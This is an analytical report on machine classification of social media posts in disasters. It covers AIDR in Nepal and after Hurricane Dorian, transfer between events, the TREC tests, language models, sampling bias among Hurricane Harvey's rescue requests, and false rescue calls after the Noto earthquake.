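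People alone could not keep up with the volume. A paid worker took about nine seconds to label a post, and the designers wanted three judgements on each. After a large typhoon in the Philippines in November 2013, the number of volunteers peaked at 500, who at that rate could label about 1,100 posts a minute. During Hurricane Sandy, Twitter users had posted up to 16,000 a minute. In a simulation, AIDR handled more than 500 posts a second, nearly twice Sandy's peak. When more posts arrive than it can process, it discards some. Discarding posts does little harm to a general picture of damage, because many repeat one another, but it could lose a rescue request.

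The simulation used posts about the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and measured the classifier's quality by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen informative post above a randomly chosen uninformative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AIDR passed 0.70 after about 1,000 labels, or about half as many when it removed near-copies first. Active learning made no significant difference.

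After the 2013 earthquake in Pakistan, OCHA asked QCRI to run AIDR, and volunteers took about six hours to produce 1,000 labels. With 500 people working at once, this would take about a minute. Only around 200 of the labels marked a post as informative. The best AUC was 0.80, which is respectable for so few examples. But an agency cannot use AUC alone to predict what share of the selected posts will be useful, because that share, called precision, depends on the base rate and AUC does not.

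### Nepal, 2015

After an earthquake struck Nepal on 25 April 2015, OCHA again asked for help. QCRI's Patrick Meier told Gulf Times, in *High tech help in earthquake relief*, that the request came within 24 hours of the first tremors. Volunteers labelled posts and pictures on MicroMappers, QCRI's website for such tasks. The resulting maps changed every hour, and at times every 15 minutes, according to Meier's blog, iRevolutions.

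Reported totals differ, partly because they count different things at different dates. Gulf Times reports that AIDR collected more than 300,000 posts, while a volunteer writing for TechChange, a training organisation, says it processed about 5 million. The Irish Times, in *How data gathering has helped in Nepal*, counts over 55,000 text items and 234,727 images behind the maps. Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Supporting decisions in crisis response* reports that more than 2,300 contributors produced a final set of only 410 images and 219 text items with locations, about 0.2% of the items in the Irish Times count. The Standby Task Force used this set in material it gave to more than 250 aid organisations.

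None of these accounts gives the live classifier's precision or says when it became usable. The best substitute is a replay by Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2016), in *Applications of Online Deep Learning for Crisis Response Using Social Media Information*. They used a neural network instead of AIDR's random forest and trained it first on other disasters, then on about 11,000 labelled Nepal posts, added in batches of 200 in the order they were written. When the network only had to separate informative posts from the rest, its performance rose at first, fell between about 2,200 and 3,900 training posts, and then steadied. When it had to sort posts into six categories, its accuracy started very low, fell until it had about 2,200 labels, and stabilised only after 3,000.

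The team suspected that the labels caused the dip. Paid workers had labelled the first 3,000 posts and AIDR's volunteers had labelled the rest, perhaps by different standards. The labels were also very uneven, with 6,698 irrelevant posts and only 351 about damage to infrastructure, so the classifier had few examples of the damage that responders badly wanted to know about.

At the pace of the Pakistan volunteers, 3,000 labels would take 18 hours. The Irish Times reports that volunteers processed 20,000 posts in 10 hours after a typhoon in the Philippines in 2012, and at that pace 3,000 would take an hour and a half. The delay therefore depends heavily on how many people volunteer. QCRI noticed that contributions for Nepal peaked after a BBC interview about the project, and an emergency service can't count on such publicity.

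TechChange lists Doctors Without Borders among the organisations that used the mapping data, but doesn't say what for. Gulf Times reports the only specific action on record: volunteers found a post by a Nepali doctor whose hospital was running low on supplies, contacted the doctor and sent medical equipment. If the account is right, the work did some good, but volunteers both found the post and acted on it. No published account identifies a decision by an aid agency that depended on AIDR's output.

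Meier also said that the maps gave responders "a good picture" of the worst-hit areas before they landed in Kathmandu, and Gulf Times calls the maps particularly useful for remote places. A separate monitoring project in Nepal gives reason to doubt this. Lüge (2015), in *Lessons Learned Social Media Monitoring during Humanitarian Crises*, found that 93% of the Twitter posts came from greater Kathmandu and concluded that monitoring was not useful for comparing needs between areas. That project started only in June, so the share may have been different in April. QCRI's maps also drew on news reports and drone footage, but a map based mainly on posts would have shown little of the mountain villages, however good the classifier was.

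Lüge describes other gaps that sorting cannot fix. The team kept only posts it could trace to Nepal, which lost about half of those written there. People rarely discussed health and protection in public, which left too little data to analyse. Most commercial tools could not analyse text in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali.

### Hurricane Dorian, 2019

The Dorian deployment produced much better figures, because people checked a large part of the output and QCRI published the counts. This time AIDR was used to find pictures of damage. QCRI had already trained the image classifiers on earlier data, so the system could start without new labels. Imran, Qazi and colleagues started it on 30 August, two days before the hurricane reached the Bahamas, and described the deployment in *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence* (2020).

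Over two weeks AIDR collected 6.9 million English-language posts and downloaded 279,819 images. Removing copies left 119,767, and a filter for cartoons, advertisements, celebrities and the like reduced these to 77,580. The last classifier marked 11,044 images as severe damage and 15,342 as mild. QCRI's partner was a volunteer emergency response team from Montgomery County, Maryland. Between the evening of 6 September and the afternoon of 8 September, 28 of its members checked 29,136 images, one person to each image. They could not judge 1,086 of them. The rest came out as follows:

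| Software's label | Images checked | Volunteers: severe | Volunteers: mild | Volunteers: no damage | Share with any damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,544 | 710 | 113 | 721 | 53% |
| Mild | 6,498 | 384 | 881 | 5,233 | 19% |
| None | 20,008 | 357 | 355 | 19,296 | 4% |

The software marked 8,042 images as damage, of which 2,088 showed any, a precision of 26%. It missed 712 of the 2,800 damage images in the sample, a recall of 75%. Imran, Qazi and colleagues report a precision of 0.89, which matches an average over both classes, "damage" and "no damage", weighted by the number of images in each. Since 90% of the images showed no damage, that figure mostly reflects how often images marked "no damage" were in fact undamaged. The reported accuracy of 76% is also a poor guide, because a program that marked every image "no damage" would have scored 90%.

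The software was still of some use. A volunteer who looked only at the images it had marked would have found damage in one in four, compared with one in ten of all the checked images. Looking only at images marked "severe" would have raised the share to about half, but would have missed 71% of the images that showed damage.

Most of the images the classifier wrongly labelled "mild" were maps of the hurricane's path. Others showed rough seas and groups of people. It also mislabelled piles of rubbish and loose timber as severe damage, and missed many flooded streets, dark scenes and aerial pictures. The team traced many of these misses to training data with too few examples of floods and strong winds, a serious gap in a tool for hurricanes. More examples of maps should easily fix the errors with maps. People can tell a rough sea from a flood, but the team expected this to remain difficult for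 software.

Timing limited the value of the checks. Organisations usually make a rapid damage assessment within 48 to 72 hours, but the volunteers began five days after the storm reached the Bahamas, although this was the same day it made landfall in North Carolina. The team planned to use the volunteers' corrections to train the system for future storms. Montgomery County's volunteers normally send a summary of their findings to a body such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but the paper does not mention any decision based on the Dorian images.

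### Why a new disaster lowers accuracy

Applying a classifier trained on one disaster to another is even harder with text. Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues cite tests in which a classifier trained on the Joplin tornado scored an AUC of 0.52 on Hurricane Sandy and 0.56 on a tornado in neighbouring Oklahoma. A classifier trained on Sandy scored 0.53 on the Oklahoma tornado. These scores are close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, even though all three disasters struck the United States within about two years.

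One cause is that vocabulary differs between disasters. A classifier that works from words and word pairs may learn that the name of a Joplin hospital marks an informative post, which does not help in Oklahoma. The subject matter also changes, even between disasters of the same type. Bird flu and the MERS coronavirus both cause epidemics, but posts about MERS may mention camels, which a classifier trained on bird flu would not connect with infection. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) concludes that AIDR needs retraining for every new disaster and every new category.

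The share of useful posts also varies between disasters. In the data Nguyen, Al Mannai and colleagues (2016) used for *Rapid Classification of Crisis-Related Data on Social Networks using Convolutional Neural Networks*, 8% of the labelled posts about a California earthquake were irrelevant, compared with 59% for Nepal. A classifier trained on the California posts would be biased towards labelling posts as relevant. The team found that labels from past disasters helped most in the first hours, when no others existed. Once volunteers had labelled posts from the current disaster, adding all the old ones made the results slightly worse or no better. The team got better results by training a classifier on the new labels first, then adding only the old posts it classified correctly.

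*Analysis of Detection Models for Disaster-Related Tweets* (Wiegmann, Kersten and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest test of event transfer. The researchers assembled the Disaster Tweet Corpus 2020 from existing collections covering 46 disasters of nine types. The abstract gives the corpus size as 123,166 posts, but the totals for the nine types add up to 129,166. For most types, the researchers trained a classifier on 3,000 posts from one or two disasters and tested it on posts from other disasters of the same type. They also tested general classifiers trained on all the types, and a list of disaster keywords. In each test, half the posts were about a disaster and half were ordinary posts from quiet periods.

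| Method | F1 | Recall | Ordinary posts wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier for one type | 0.888 | 84% | 3.8% |
| Best general classifier | 0.906 | 88% | 6.2% |
| Keyword list | 0.621 | 45% | 1.9% |

These are good results for unseen disasters of a familiar type, and much better than the earlier tornado tests, partly because telling disaster posts from ordinary chatter is easier than telling informative disaster posts from uninformative ones. Classifiers trained on one type of disaster and tested on another did badly, averaging an F1 of 0.491, a loss of 0.397, mainly because they rejected most of the posts they were given. A flood classifier may therefore miss posts about an epidemic. The general classifier avoids much of this risk, but it still found only 66% of the posts about rare events, which included the 2013 meteor in Russia and haze in Singapore.

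The 3.8% is a false-positive rate on ordinary posts, so it doesn't count missed disaster posts. Wiegmann and colleagues warn that it may still be too high for real use, where one post in 10,000, or even fewer, may concern a disaster. At a rate of one in 10,000 and with 84% recall, only about one in every 450 selected posts would be relevant, a precision of about 0.2%. An agency would need to filter posts by keyword before classifying them, which would cause it to miss more disaster posts.

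### The TREC Incident Streams tests

*Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022) describes the TREC Incident Streams evaluations, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run from 2018 to 2021. Research groups received labelled posts from past disasters for training, then unlabelled posts from different disasters for testing. Their software had to assign each post one or more of 25 types, such as "calls for help" or "road blockages", and a priority between 0 and 1. The organisers converted the priority into four levels, from low to critical, and compared the types and levels with labels from paid assessors.

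The priority score improves on a test of relevance alone. A plea for rescue and a report of a cancelled concert may both be relevant, but an officer with ten minutes needs to see the plea first. The organisers also singled out six types as "actionable", including requests for search and rescue and reports of new threats.

Assessors could not label every post, so from 2020 they pooled the posts that each competing system ranked highest and labelled only those. In 2021 they labelled about 2,600 posts per disaster, from collections that averaged nearly 35,000. A system outside the competition gets no credit for finding an important post that all the competing systems ranked low, because nobody labelled it. Pooling may also favour the kinds of message that appear in every disaster over those specific to one. When the organisers labelled more posts per disaster, scores tended to fall but the order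 of the systems hardly changed, so the tests are probably better for comparing systems than for predicting how well one would work in an operations centre.

The assessors labelled 136,263 posts from 98 disasters. Among the posts with pictures, they gave the lowest priority to those showing damage and the highest to weather forecasts. During Hurricane Dorian, AIDR was used to find pictures of damage, and many of its errors were maps of the storm's path. Damage pictures could still be useful for a damage survey, since the assessors were judging urgency. But their ratings suggest that an agency should ask its staff what they need before anyone trains a classifier to find it.

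### Language models and the wait for labels

A large language model that works from written descriptions of the categories can start sorting posts in the first minutes of a disaster, without the hours of labelling that AIDR needs. It should also depend less on place names and hashtags from past events. It is harder to know how accurate it is on posts from an event for which it has seen no examples.

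Sherritt, Nejadgholi and Amini (2025), in *WildFireCan-MMD*, compared the two approaches on 4,688 labelled posts with images about Canadian wildfires from 2022 to 2024. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, descriptions of 13 categories but no labelled examples. They also trained a smaller model on 80% of the posts. On the other 20%, the trained model reached an F1 of 0.83, which they report as 23% better than gpt-4o-mini. Local labels clearly helped, but the test posts came from the same fires as the training posts, and a post with several pictures counted as several samples with the same text, which could appear in both the training and test sets. The trained model therefore had an advantage over gpt-4o-mini that it would lose in the next fire season. The size of the gap is also out of date, because the language models of late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini.

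Other teams train the language model itself on labelled crisis posts. A group at Texas A&M University trained CrisisSense-LLM this way to label each post by type of event, whether it is informative, and what kind of humanitarian information it contains. In November 2026, the university's announcement, *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication*, described it as still under development and not yet used in an active disaster. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. The group wants to turn the model into an assistant that emergency staff can question in conversation. That would make it easier to use but could also hide the posts on which an answer is based, which AIDR's users could read.

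### Dependence on one company's data

Nearly all of these results use posts from Twitter, now X. AIDR collects posts from Twitter's live stream, and the TREC organisers obtained their larger samples through an agreement with the company. After Twitter announced the end of free access in 2023, volunteer groups could no longer count on collecting millions of posts by entering keywords, as QCRI did for Dorian. Sherritt and colleagues collected their wildfire posts through X's paid "Pro" tier.

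The loss affects testing as well as live use. Sherritt and colleagues share their labels and the posts' ID numbers, but not the text or pictures. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, or to try a newer language model on posts about the same fires, has to get those from X.

Paid access also has to be in place before a disaster. In the first two days after the Nepal earthquake, more than two million posts mentioned it. Lüge's project there took close to three weeks to choose and contract its software, and by the time it started, the volume of posts had fallen almost to its level before the earthquake. An agency that waits for an emergency to negotiate with a data supplier could also miss the early days of heavy posting.

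A contract with X gives an agency access only to posts on X, and some people who used to post there now use other platforms. Lüge's team already needed several products to follow news sites, blogs and social media, and one of them could not process Nepali. People also write differently on each platform, so a classifier trained on short public posts full of hashtags may do worse on long messages in a local Facebook group. Agencies therefore have to test how well a classifier transfers between platforms as well.

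## Hurricane Harvey: who asked for help on Twitter and who was missing

In August 2017, people in and around Houston, Texas, posted their home addresses on Twitter and asked to be rescued by boat. Who could post mattered because a single post could be the only sign that a household was in danger.

Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August, stalled over the Houston area and dropped more than 1.5 metres of rain in places. At the peak, emergency calls came in at about eleven times the normal rate. Many people who could not get through turned to social media, and volunteers with boats searched the posts for addresses. A volunteer account, @HarveyRescue, asked people to post their full address, telephone number and the number of people stranded, with the hashtag #HarveySOS, but the US Coast Guard advised people not to report their situation on social media.

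Published rescue totals range from about 17,000 to more than 60,000, and they leave out people who needed rescue but never got it. Without a count of everyone in need, nobody can calculate the recall of a list of Twitter requests. Researchers have instead compared the posts with census data, rainfall and damage records to find out which places were missing.

### From 47 million posts to 824 addresses

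For *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, a team led from Texas A&M University bought 47 million posts that contained words such as "harvey", "flood" or "rescue". They kept only original posts in English with a five-digit number beginning with 77, as local ZIP codes (US postcodes) do. The team read the remaining 3,062 posts and identified 1,865 rescue requests. Removing repeated addresses and a few with the wrong ZIP code left 824 places.

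Many of the requests were hard to find or to act on. An agency that followed only #harveysos, the most common hashtag, would have seen about 10% of them, and 46% did not mention any organisation's account. In 39% of requests, the post lacked either a full address or information about the people in danger, such as how many there were or whether anyone was ill. A full address appeared in 89% of requests, but the share is probably lower for rescue requests in general, because the filter kept only posts with a number that looked like a local ZIP code and would have rejected the invented Mill Street post in the first section.

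Of the 824 places, 341 (41%) were in zones that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rated as minimal flood risk, 192 were in moderate-risk zones, and 158 were in high-risk zones. The other 133 had no rating, mainly because FEMA's map did not cover the Beaumont–Port Arthur area. Among the places with a rating, 49% were in minimal-risk zones. Many more people may live in those zones, so this share doesn't show that a house there was as likely to flood as any other. But an agency that planned its rescues from the flood map alone would have prepared for only about half of the requests from rated places.

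The team took the requests at face value. False ones became a serious problem after the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan.

### Vulnerable areas posted less about the storm but asked for rescue more

Zou, Lam and colleagues, in *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, compared 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana. They used a random 1% sample of Twitter posts from 17 August to 12 September 2017 and calculated

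Ratio = posts about the storm ÷ posts on any subject

The ratio adjusts for differences between counties in the number of Twitter users. Over the whole period, it was higher in counties with more rain, stronger wind, higher incomes and more people aged 17 to 29. During the nine days of the storm, it was lower in counties with more mobile homes, more households headed by women and more homes without a telephone. These three variables and rainfall together accounted for 48% of the variation between counties.

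The exact list of variables deserves little weight. Zou and colleagues used stepwise regression, in which software picked the best-fitting variables from 17 candidates. With only 76 counties, one or two variables could be on the list by chance, and the list differed in each phase of the disaster. The general pattern is more convincing because the simple correlations for income, employment and access to a vehicle were consistent with each other.

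Samuels and Taylor (2019), in *Applied Methodology for Identifying Hurricane-Induced Social Media Signal Changes in Vulnerable Populations*, looked at much smaller areas. They divided Houston into hexagons of 5 square kilometres and kept those where the storm had destroyed at least one building. For each day of the storm, they compared a hexagon's posts with its own record from 3 to 17 August:

Deviation = (posts that day − average daily posts before the storm) ÷ standard deviation before the storm

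Earlier studies had found that posting usually rises where a hurricane does a lot of damage. In these badly damaged areas, however, the deviation was lower where more elderly people, disabled people and people without vehicles lived. The strongest correlations, about −0.28, came three to five days after the heaviest rain. They are weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in the hexagons' rankings. Samuels and Taylor used the number of vulnerable people in each hexagon instead of their share of the population, so part of the effect may come from crowded areas, which contain more people of every kind.

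In her doctoral thesis, *Mind the Gaps*, Samuels (2020) repeated the comparison using posts per person and percentages of the population, which largely removes that problem. Social vulnerability predicted Twitter activity during the crisis better than damage to buildings did. People in vulnerable areas posted less, and this relationship was stronger after the storm arrived than in the weeks before it.

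The rescue requests show the opposite pattern. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* calculated the share of households that asked for rescue in each census block group, a unit of 600 to 3,000 people. The share was higher where income and employment were lower, and where more residents were over 65 or African American. The correlations were again modest, at −0.32 for employment and 0.28 for the share of African American residents.

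Feng, Shao and Lin (2022), in *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey*, found something similar in data from a Red Cross website where people could ask for help by placing a pin on a map. The site recorded 7,453 requests covering 40,280 people. Request rates were higher in ZIP codes with more poverty and more flooded houses, so the pattern is not limited to Twitter.

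The results are compatible because the studies measured different things:

| | County study | Study of damaged areas | Study of rescue requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts counted | Any post about the storm | Posts on any subject | Requests for rescue |
| Size of area | A county | 5 square kilometres | 600 to 3,000 people |
| Compared with | All posts from the county | The area's own posts before the storm | Number of households |
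| Areas left out | Counties with few posts | Areas with no posts before the storm, or no destroyed building | Block groups with no requests |
| Result in vulnerable areas | Fewer posts | Fewer posts | More requests |

A message of sympathy for Houston counts as a post about the storm but not as a rescue request. County figures also can't separate a flooded trailer park from a dry suburb a few kilometres away. The method of normalising matters most. Dividing storm posts by all posts mainly measures how much a county's Twitter users talk about the storm. Dividing rescue requests by households gives a number that depends on two things:

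Requests per household = share of households in need × share of those households that post

Suppose 10% of households in a poor, low-lying neighbourhood need rescue, and 10% of those post a request on Twitter. That makes 1 request per 100 households. In a richer neighbourhood on higher ground, 2% need rescue and 30% of those post, which makes 0.6 requests per 100 households. The Twitter data miss 90% of the households that need rescue in the poor neighbourhood, compared with 70% in the richer one. An analyst who looked only at the higher rate of requests from the poor neighbourhood might wrongly conclude that Twitter represents it well.

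The Harvey data fit this explanation, because block groups with higher request rates also tended to have lower ground and more rain. The explanation remains unproven, since nobody has counted the households in need independently of the requests. The correlations also leave out the 2,959 of 3,333 block groups that had no requests. Some of those were dry, but people in others may have needed help and not posted.

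### Why people are missing from the data

Some people were missing from Twitter because they had no account. *Use of Twitter in disaster rescue* (Mihunov, Lam and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 195 people who had asked for rescue on Twitter during Harvey. It found that 80% had a job, 70% had a household income above $50,000 and 81% owned their home, compared with 63%, 50% and 43% for Houston residents. The real difference may be smaller, because the respondents belonged to a survey company's panel and came from flooded ZIP codes across 37 Texas counties and part of Louisiana, while many of the comparison figures cover only the city of Houston.

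The gap varied between minorities. African Americans made up 27% of respondents and 22% of Houston's residents, while white Hispanic people made up 17% of respondents and 45% of residents. The survey is consistent with the finding that poorer neighbourhoods sent more requests, since the better-off people in a poor neighbourhood may write most of its posts.

There was a similar gap during Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida a few weeks after Harvey. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports* describes research in which poorer inland communities in Pinellas County were absent from social media.

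The same 2022 paper also describes a study of typhoon recovery. A year after the typhoon, many low-income participants were still in temporary housing, while middle-class social media users had recovered well, some of them helped by the attention their posts received.

People with an account still need power and a connection to post. Samuels notes that people on low incomes often depend on free Wi-Fi at work or in cafés, which close during a disaster. A neighbourhood that posts normally at other times can therefore go quiet in a flood, and figures on who has an account won't predict this. Relatives elsewhere can post for some of these people. Other people have an account and a connection but ask for help in another way. In the survey by Mihunov and colleagues, 402 Twitter users had needed rescue during Harvey, and only 49% of them asked for it on Twitter.

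The Harvey researchers also kept only English posts, so they lost every request in Spanish. It is unclear how much this distorted the map. Feng and colleagues' paper doesn't help answer this because its abstract reports higher request rates where more people spoke limited English, while its results section reports the opposite.

Dialect can have the same effect. Many systems begin by identifying the language of each post and discarding those that are not in English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested this step on 20,000 posts from 2013. They used a statistical model that links words to the census make-up of the neighbourhoods where people use them, and selected posts whose wording it associated strongly with either African American or white neighbourhoods. The table gives the share that Twitter's own software recognised as English:

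| Length of post | African American-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| 6 to 10 words | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| 11 to 15 words | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| More than 15 words | 98.5% | 95.1% |

A system that kept only posts tagged as English would have discarded 46% of the shortest African American-aligned posts and 26% of the shortest white-aligned ones. Another popular program classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" ("finna" means "about to") as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The gap nearly disappears for posts longer than ten words, so it would have had little effect on a rescue request with a full address. It matters more for burst detection and damage maps, which also use very short posts. These tools are old, and the gap may be quite different in current software.

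Differences between languages also persist after this first step. *Overcoming Language Disparity in Online Content Classification with Multimodal Learning* (2022) reports an F1 score 9.5% lower for Spanish than for English on a task of sorting crisis posts, when each language had its own model. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, tested six language models on posts from 19 disasters, and all six did better on posts from English-speaking countries. The best, GPT-4o, still reached an F1 of 0.76 on posts from other countries, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Results from older methods are also encouraging. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (2022), classifiers trained on crisis posts in languages such as English reached an F1 of 0.80 on languages such as Spanish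 or Italian, though on the easier task of separating crisis posts from unrelated ones.

Finally, a system may interpret a post correctly but fail to identify where it came from. In Houston, the mapping service found 1,028 of 1,031 full addresses. But few posts include coordinates, and programs that guess a user's location do significantly worse for rural users, according to research cited in *Measuring, Understanding, and Classifying News Media Sympathy on Twitter after Crisis Events* (2018). *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) notes that a reviewer can easily dismiss a wrong location, but a missed one may never be noticed.

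### Sending boats in proportion to posts

Suppose a flood leaves 100 households in each of two districts in need of rescue. In the first district, 60 of them post a request, but only 15 do in the second, where fewer people have accounts and the power is out. The rescue agency has 50 boats. Each can rescue four households that night by searching the streets around the posts, so there are just enough boats for all 200 households.

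The first district gets 40 boats because 80% of the posts come from there, and the second gets 10. The first district's boats could rescue 160 households, but only 100 need rescue, so 15 boats sit idle. The second district's boats rescue 40 households and leave 60 behind. With 25 boats in each district, all 200 households would be rescued.

A better classifier would not change this result, because the example already assumes that the software finds every request and makes no mistakes. If the agency knew that households in the second district were a quarter as likely to post, it could count each of their posts four times and split the boats evenly. But it would probably have only figures from normal times. If those showed the second district posting half as much as the first, the agency would count its posts twice and send it 17 boats, which would still leave 32 households behind. If the district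 had sent no posts, multiplying them would not help.

### A fairness audit that found almost no bias

Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023) expected that a model trained on Harvey's rescue requests would be biased against vulnerable neighbourhoods, and they tested this in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*. The model predicted the number of requests per 1,000 households in a block group from seven features, including elevation, the share of rented homes and the share of roads in flood zones.

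The team checked the predictions against nine attributes: a government index of social vulnerability, its four components, and four measures of access to computers, smartphones and the internet. For each attribute, they compared the least vulnerable or best-connected quarter of block groups with the rest. They used three ratios, in which S is the model's prediction, Y is the actual request rate and A is the group:

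- Independence, P(S | A = 1) ÷ P(S | A = 0), compares the predictions for the two groups.
- Separation, P(S | Y, A = 1) ÷ P(S | Y, A = 0), compares the predictions for block groups with the same actual request rate.
- Sufficiency, P(Y | S, A = 1) ÷ P(Y | S, A = 0), compares the actual request rates of block groups with the same prediction.

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the team treated anything above 1.25 as unfair. Of the 27 ratios, 26 were between 1.00 and 1.03. The highest, 1.12, was the sufficiency ratio for housing and transport. The team did detect bias when they applied the same method to a well-known set of Boston house prices, where the independence ratio was 11.45 for a variable based on the share of Black residents.

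The audit cannot detect people who are absent from the data, because Y measures the rate of requests rather than need. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 households in a secure neighbourhood need rescue, and all of them ask for it. In a vulnerable neighbourhood, 20 in every 1,000 need rescue, but only half of them ask. The request rate is 10 per 1,000 in both places, and a perfect model predicts 10 for both. All three ratios equal 1, yet the model misses half of the households in danger in the vulnerable neighbourhood, because they appear in neither S nor Y.

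The choice of training data made the problem worse. Of 3,017 Houston-area block groups, the team trained the model on 531 that had sent requests and left out nearly all the others because they had sent none. Counties north of the city had severe flooding but few requests. The model also explained only 19% of the variation in request rates. A weak model can easily pass the independence test, because even a useless model that predicted the same rate everywhere would pass perfectly.

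The overlap between the team's two lists gives a rough estimate of how many requests were missing. The team had 962 requests from Twitter and 1,229 that volunteers had collected from social media and online forms, with 383 on both lists. If the lists were independent samples of all requests, the total would be about 962 × 1,229 ÷ 383, or nearly 3,100, and around 1,300 requests would be on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because the volunteers took some of their requests from social media, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. The estimate also covers only people who asked for help somewhere. Mihunov and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be incomplete and suggest using indirect indicators to estimate how many people needed rescue but could not reach the volunteers.

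### FEMA's estimates had gaps too

An agency that ignored Twitter would also have missed some of the damage. Researchers at Rice University in Houston compared FEMA's damage estimates with more than a million posts from 25 August to 8 September 2017. The estimates missed 46% of the damage reported on Twitter, according to Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018). The full study, *Lessons from Harvey*, adds that FEMA's initial estimates can miss heavily damaged areas and often arrive several weeks late.

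The 46% is a share of the Twitter reports, so it doesn't show how much of the damage FEMA recorded was never posted about. The university's announcement also doesn't mention whether anyone inspected the buildings. Even so, the figure is good evidence that posts can add places to an official damage map, though it doesn't support removing places because few or no posts came from them.

FEMA's flood zones were also an imperfect guide. Feng and colleagues found no relationship between a ZIP code's rate of Red Cross requests and the share of its land in high-risk zones. At a smaller scale, however, flood-zone area was one of the seven features that helped predict requests in the 2023 model.

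A drop in posting can also be a sign of damage. Samuels and Taylor cite earlier work on Harvey in which falls in Twitter activity in some areas were as strongly correlated with damage as rises were in others. An agency could therefore look for flooded areas where people are posting less than usual. But this works only where people posted enough beforehand for a drop to be detectable. When Samuels divided Houston into areas of one square kilometre, she had to exclude 53% of the city because it had too few posts.

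## The 2024 Noto earthquake: false calls for rescue

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula at 4:10 p.m. on 1 January 2024, a holiday, and destroyed more than 2,000 homes in the city of Wajima alone. Within hours, people on X were posting addresses in Ishikawa Prefecture where they said someone was trapped under a collapsed house. Some of these pleas were real, but others came from people who were nowhere near the peninsula and had made up the victims. Researchers who mapped rescue requests after Hurricane Harvey had taken them at face value, but nobody could safely do that after the Noto earthquake.

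### Crews sent to empty addresses

Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル活用動向等に関する調査*, a survey for Japan's communications ministry, gives the fullest account of how the false requests affected responders. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the institute held 57 interviews with local governments, hospitals, companies and other organisations. Municipal staff described calls from people outside the disaster area who had read on social media that someone was under a building and asked the town to send help. Staff wrote the reports on a whiteboard in the emergency headquarters and shared them with the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. The authorities felt they had to respond to each call, but crews repeatedly found nobody. In one case, the police set off to free people from a building that did not exist.

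The institute found no case of municipal staff acting on a post they had seen themselves, partly because they were too busy at first to look at social media. The false requests still reached them by telephone, so an agency can't protect itself by ignoring social media. A call may also be harder to judge than the post behind it, because the caller passes on an address but probably not the account's other posts or the number of identical copies. In addition, three callers who have read the same post sound like three separate witnesses.

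It is unclear how often this happened. Mitsubishi Research Institute mentions many such cases but does not count them, and its interviewees were recalling events from about a year earlier. It did not interview police forces. Finding no one at an address also does not prove that the call was a hoax, since neighbours may have pulled the person out before the crew arrived.

In July 2024, a 25-year-old company employee from Saitama Prefecture, near Tokyo, became the first person arrested over false posts about the earthquake. According to The Japan Times, he admitted posing as a victim. Police believe he posted about a dozen times on 1 January that his family was trapped under a collapsed house, giving an address in Wajima that he had copied from a map on his phone. Someone living outside Ishikawa saw the posts and alerted the city. Officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and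 no one injured. Because the address was real, geocoding software would have mapped it easily.

### Where the figure of one in ten comes from

The best-known estimate of the problem comes from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research body. At the time, its D-SUMM software was analysing a 10% sample of all Japanese-language posts on X. Torisawa (2024), in *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介*, gave the results to a ministry study group. In the first 24 hours the software extracted 16,739 reports about the disaster, of which 1,091 were rescue requests. For 254 of those requests it had also found a post that appeared to contradict them. NICT checked these 254 and judged 104 to be false, so the share of known false requests is

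104 ÷ 1,091 = 9.5%

According to Torisawa, the staff checked pleas by looking up whether an address existed, comparing posts with press reports about hoaxes, searching the web, and noting whether X had suspended the account. If they could trace a plea to its first author, they read that person's other posts, because a real victim might have written later about what happened. Nobody went to the addresses. This is weaker than the checking described in *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, an English summary on nippon.com, which says the posts were compared with information about actual damage. Torisawa warns that individual judgements may be wrong and that the true number of false requests could be higher or lower.

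The other 90.5% of requests in this estimate were not necessarily good reasons to send a crew. NICT did not check the roughly 837 requests that nobody had contradicted. Even a truthful request may have been out of date by the time someone read it, repeated an earlier post, or come from a household that neighbours had already helped.

The breakdown by city changes the picture considerably. The last column comes from the Mitsubishi Research Institute report, and the others from Torisawa:

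| Place named in the request | Posts in the sample | Posts with an apparent contradiction | Posts NICT judged false | Homes destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wajima | 306 | 150 | 0 | 2,281 |
| Suzu | 268 | 8 | 8 | 1,731 |
| Nanao | 101 | 96 | 96 | 392 |
| Ishikawa, no town given | 219 | 0 | 0 | – |

Nanao accounts for 96 of the 104 false posts. A single contradicting post was enough for the software to question all 96, and all of them matched hoaxes described in the press. They were probably copies of one story, or of very few. Therefore, although one in ten posts requesting rescue was false, the share of reported emergencies that were invented may have been much smaller. An agency needs both numbers, because the first determines how much its staff have to read and the second how many useless trips its crews might make.

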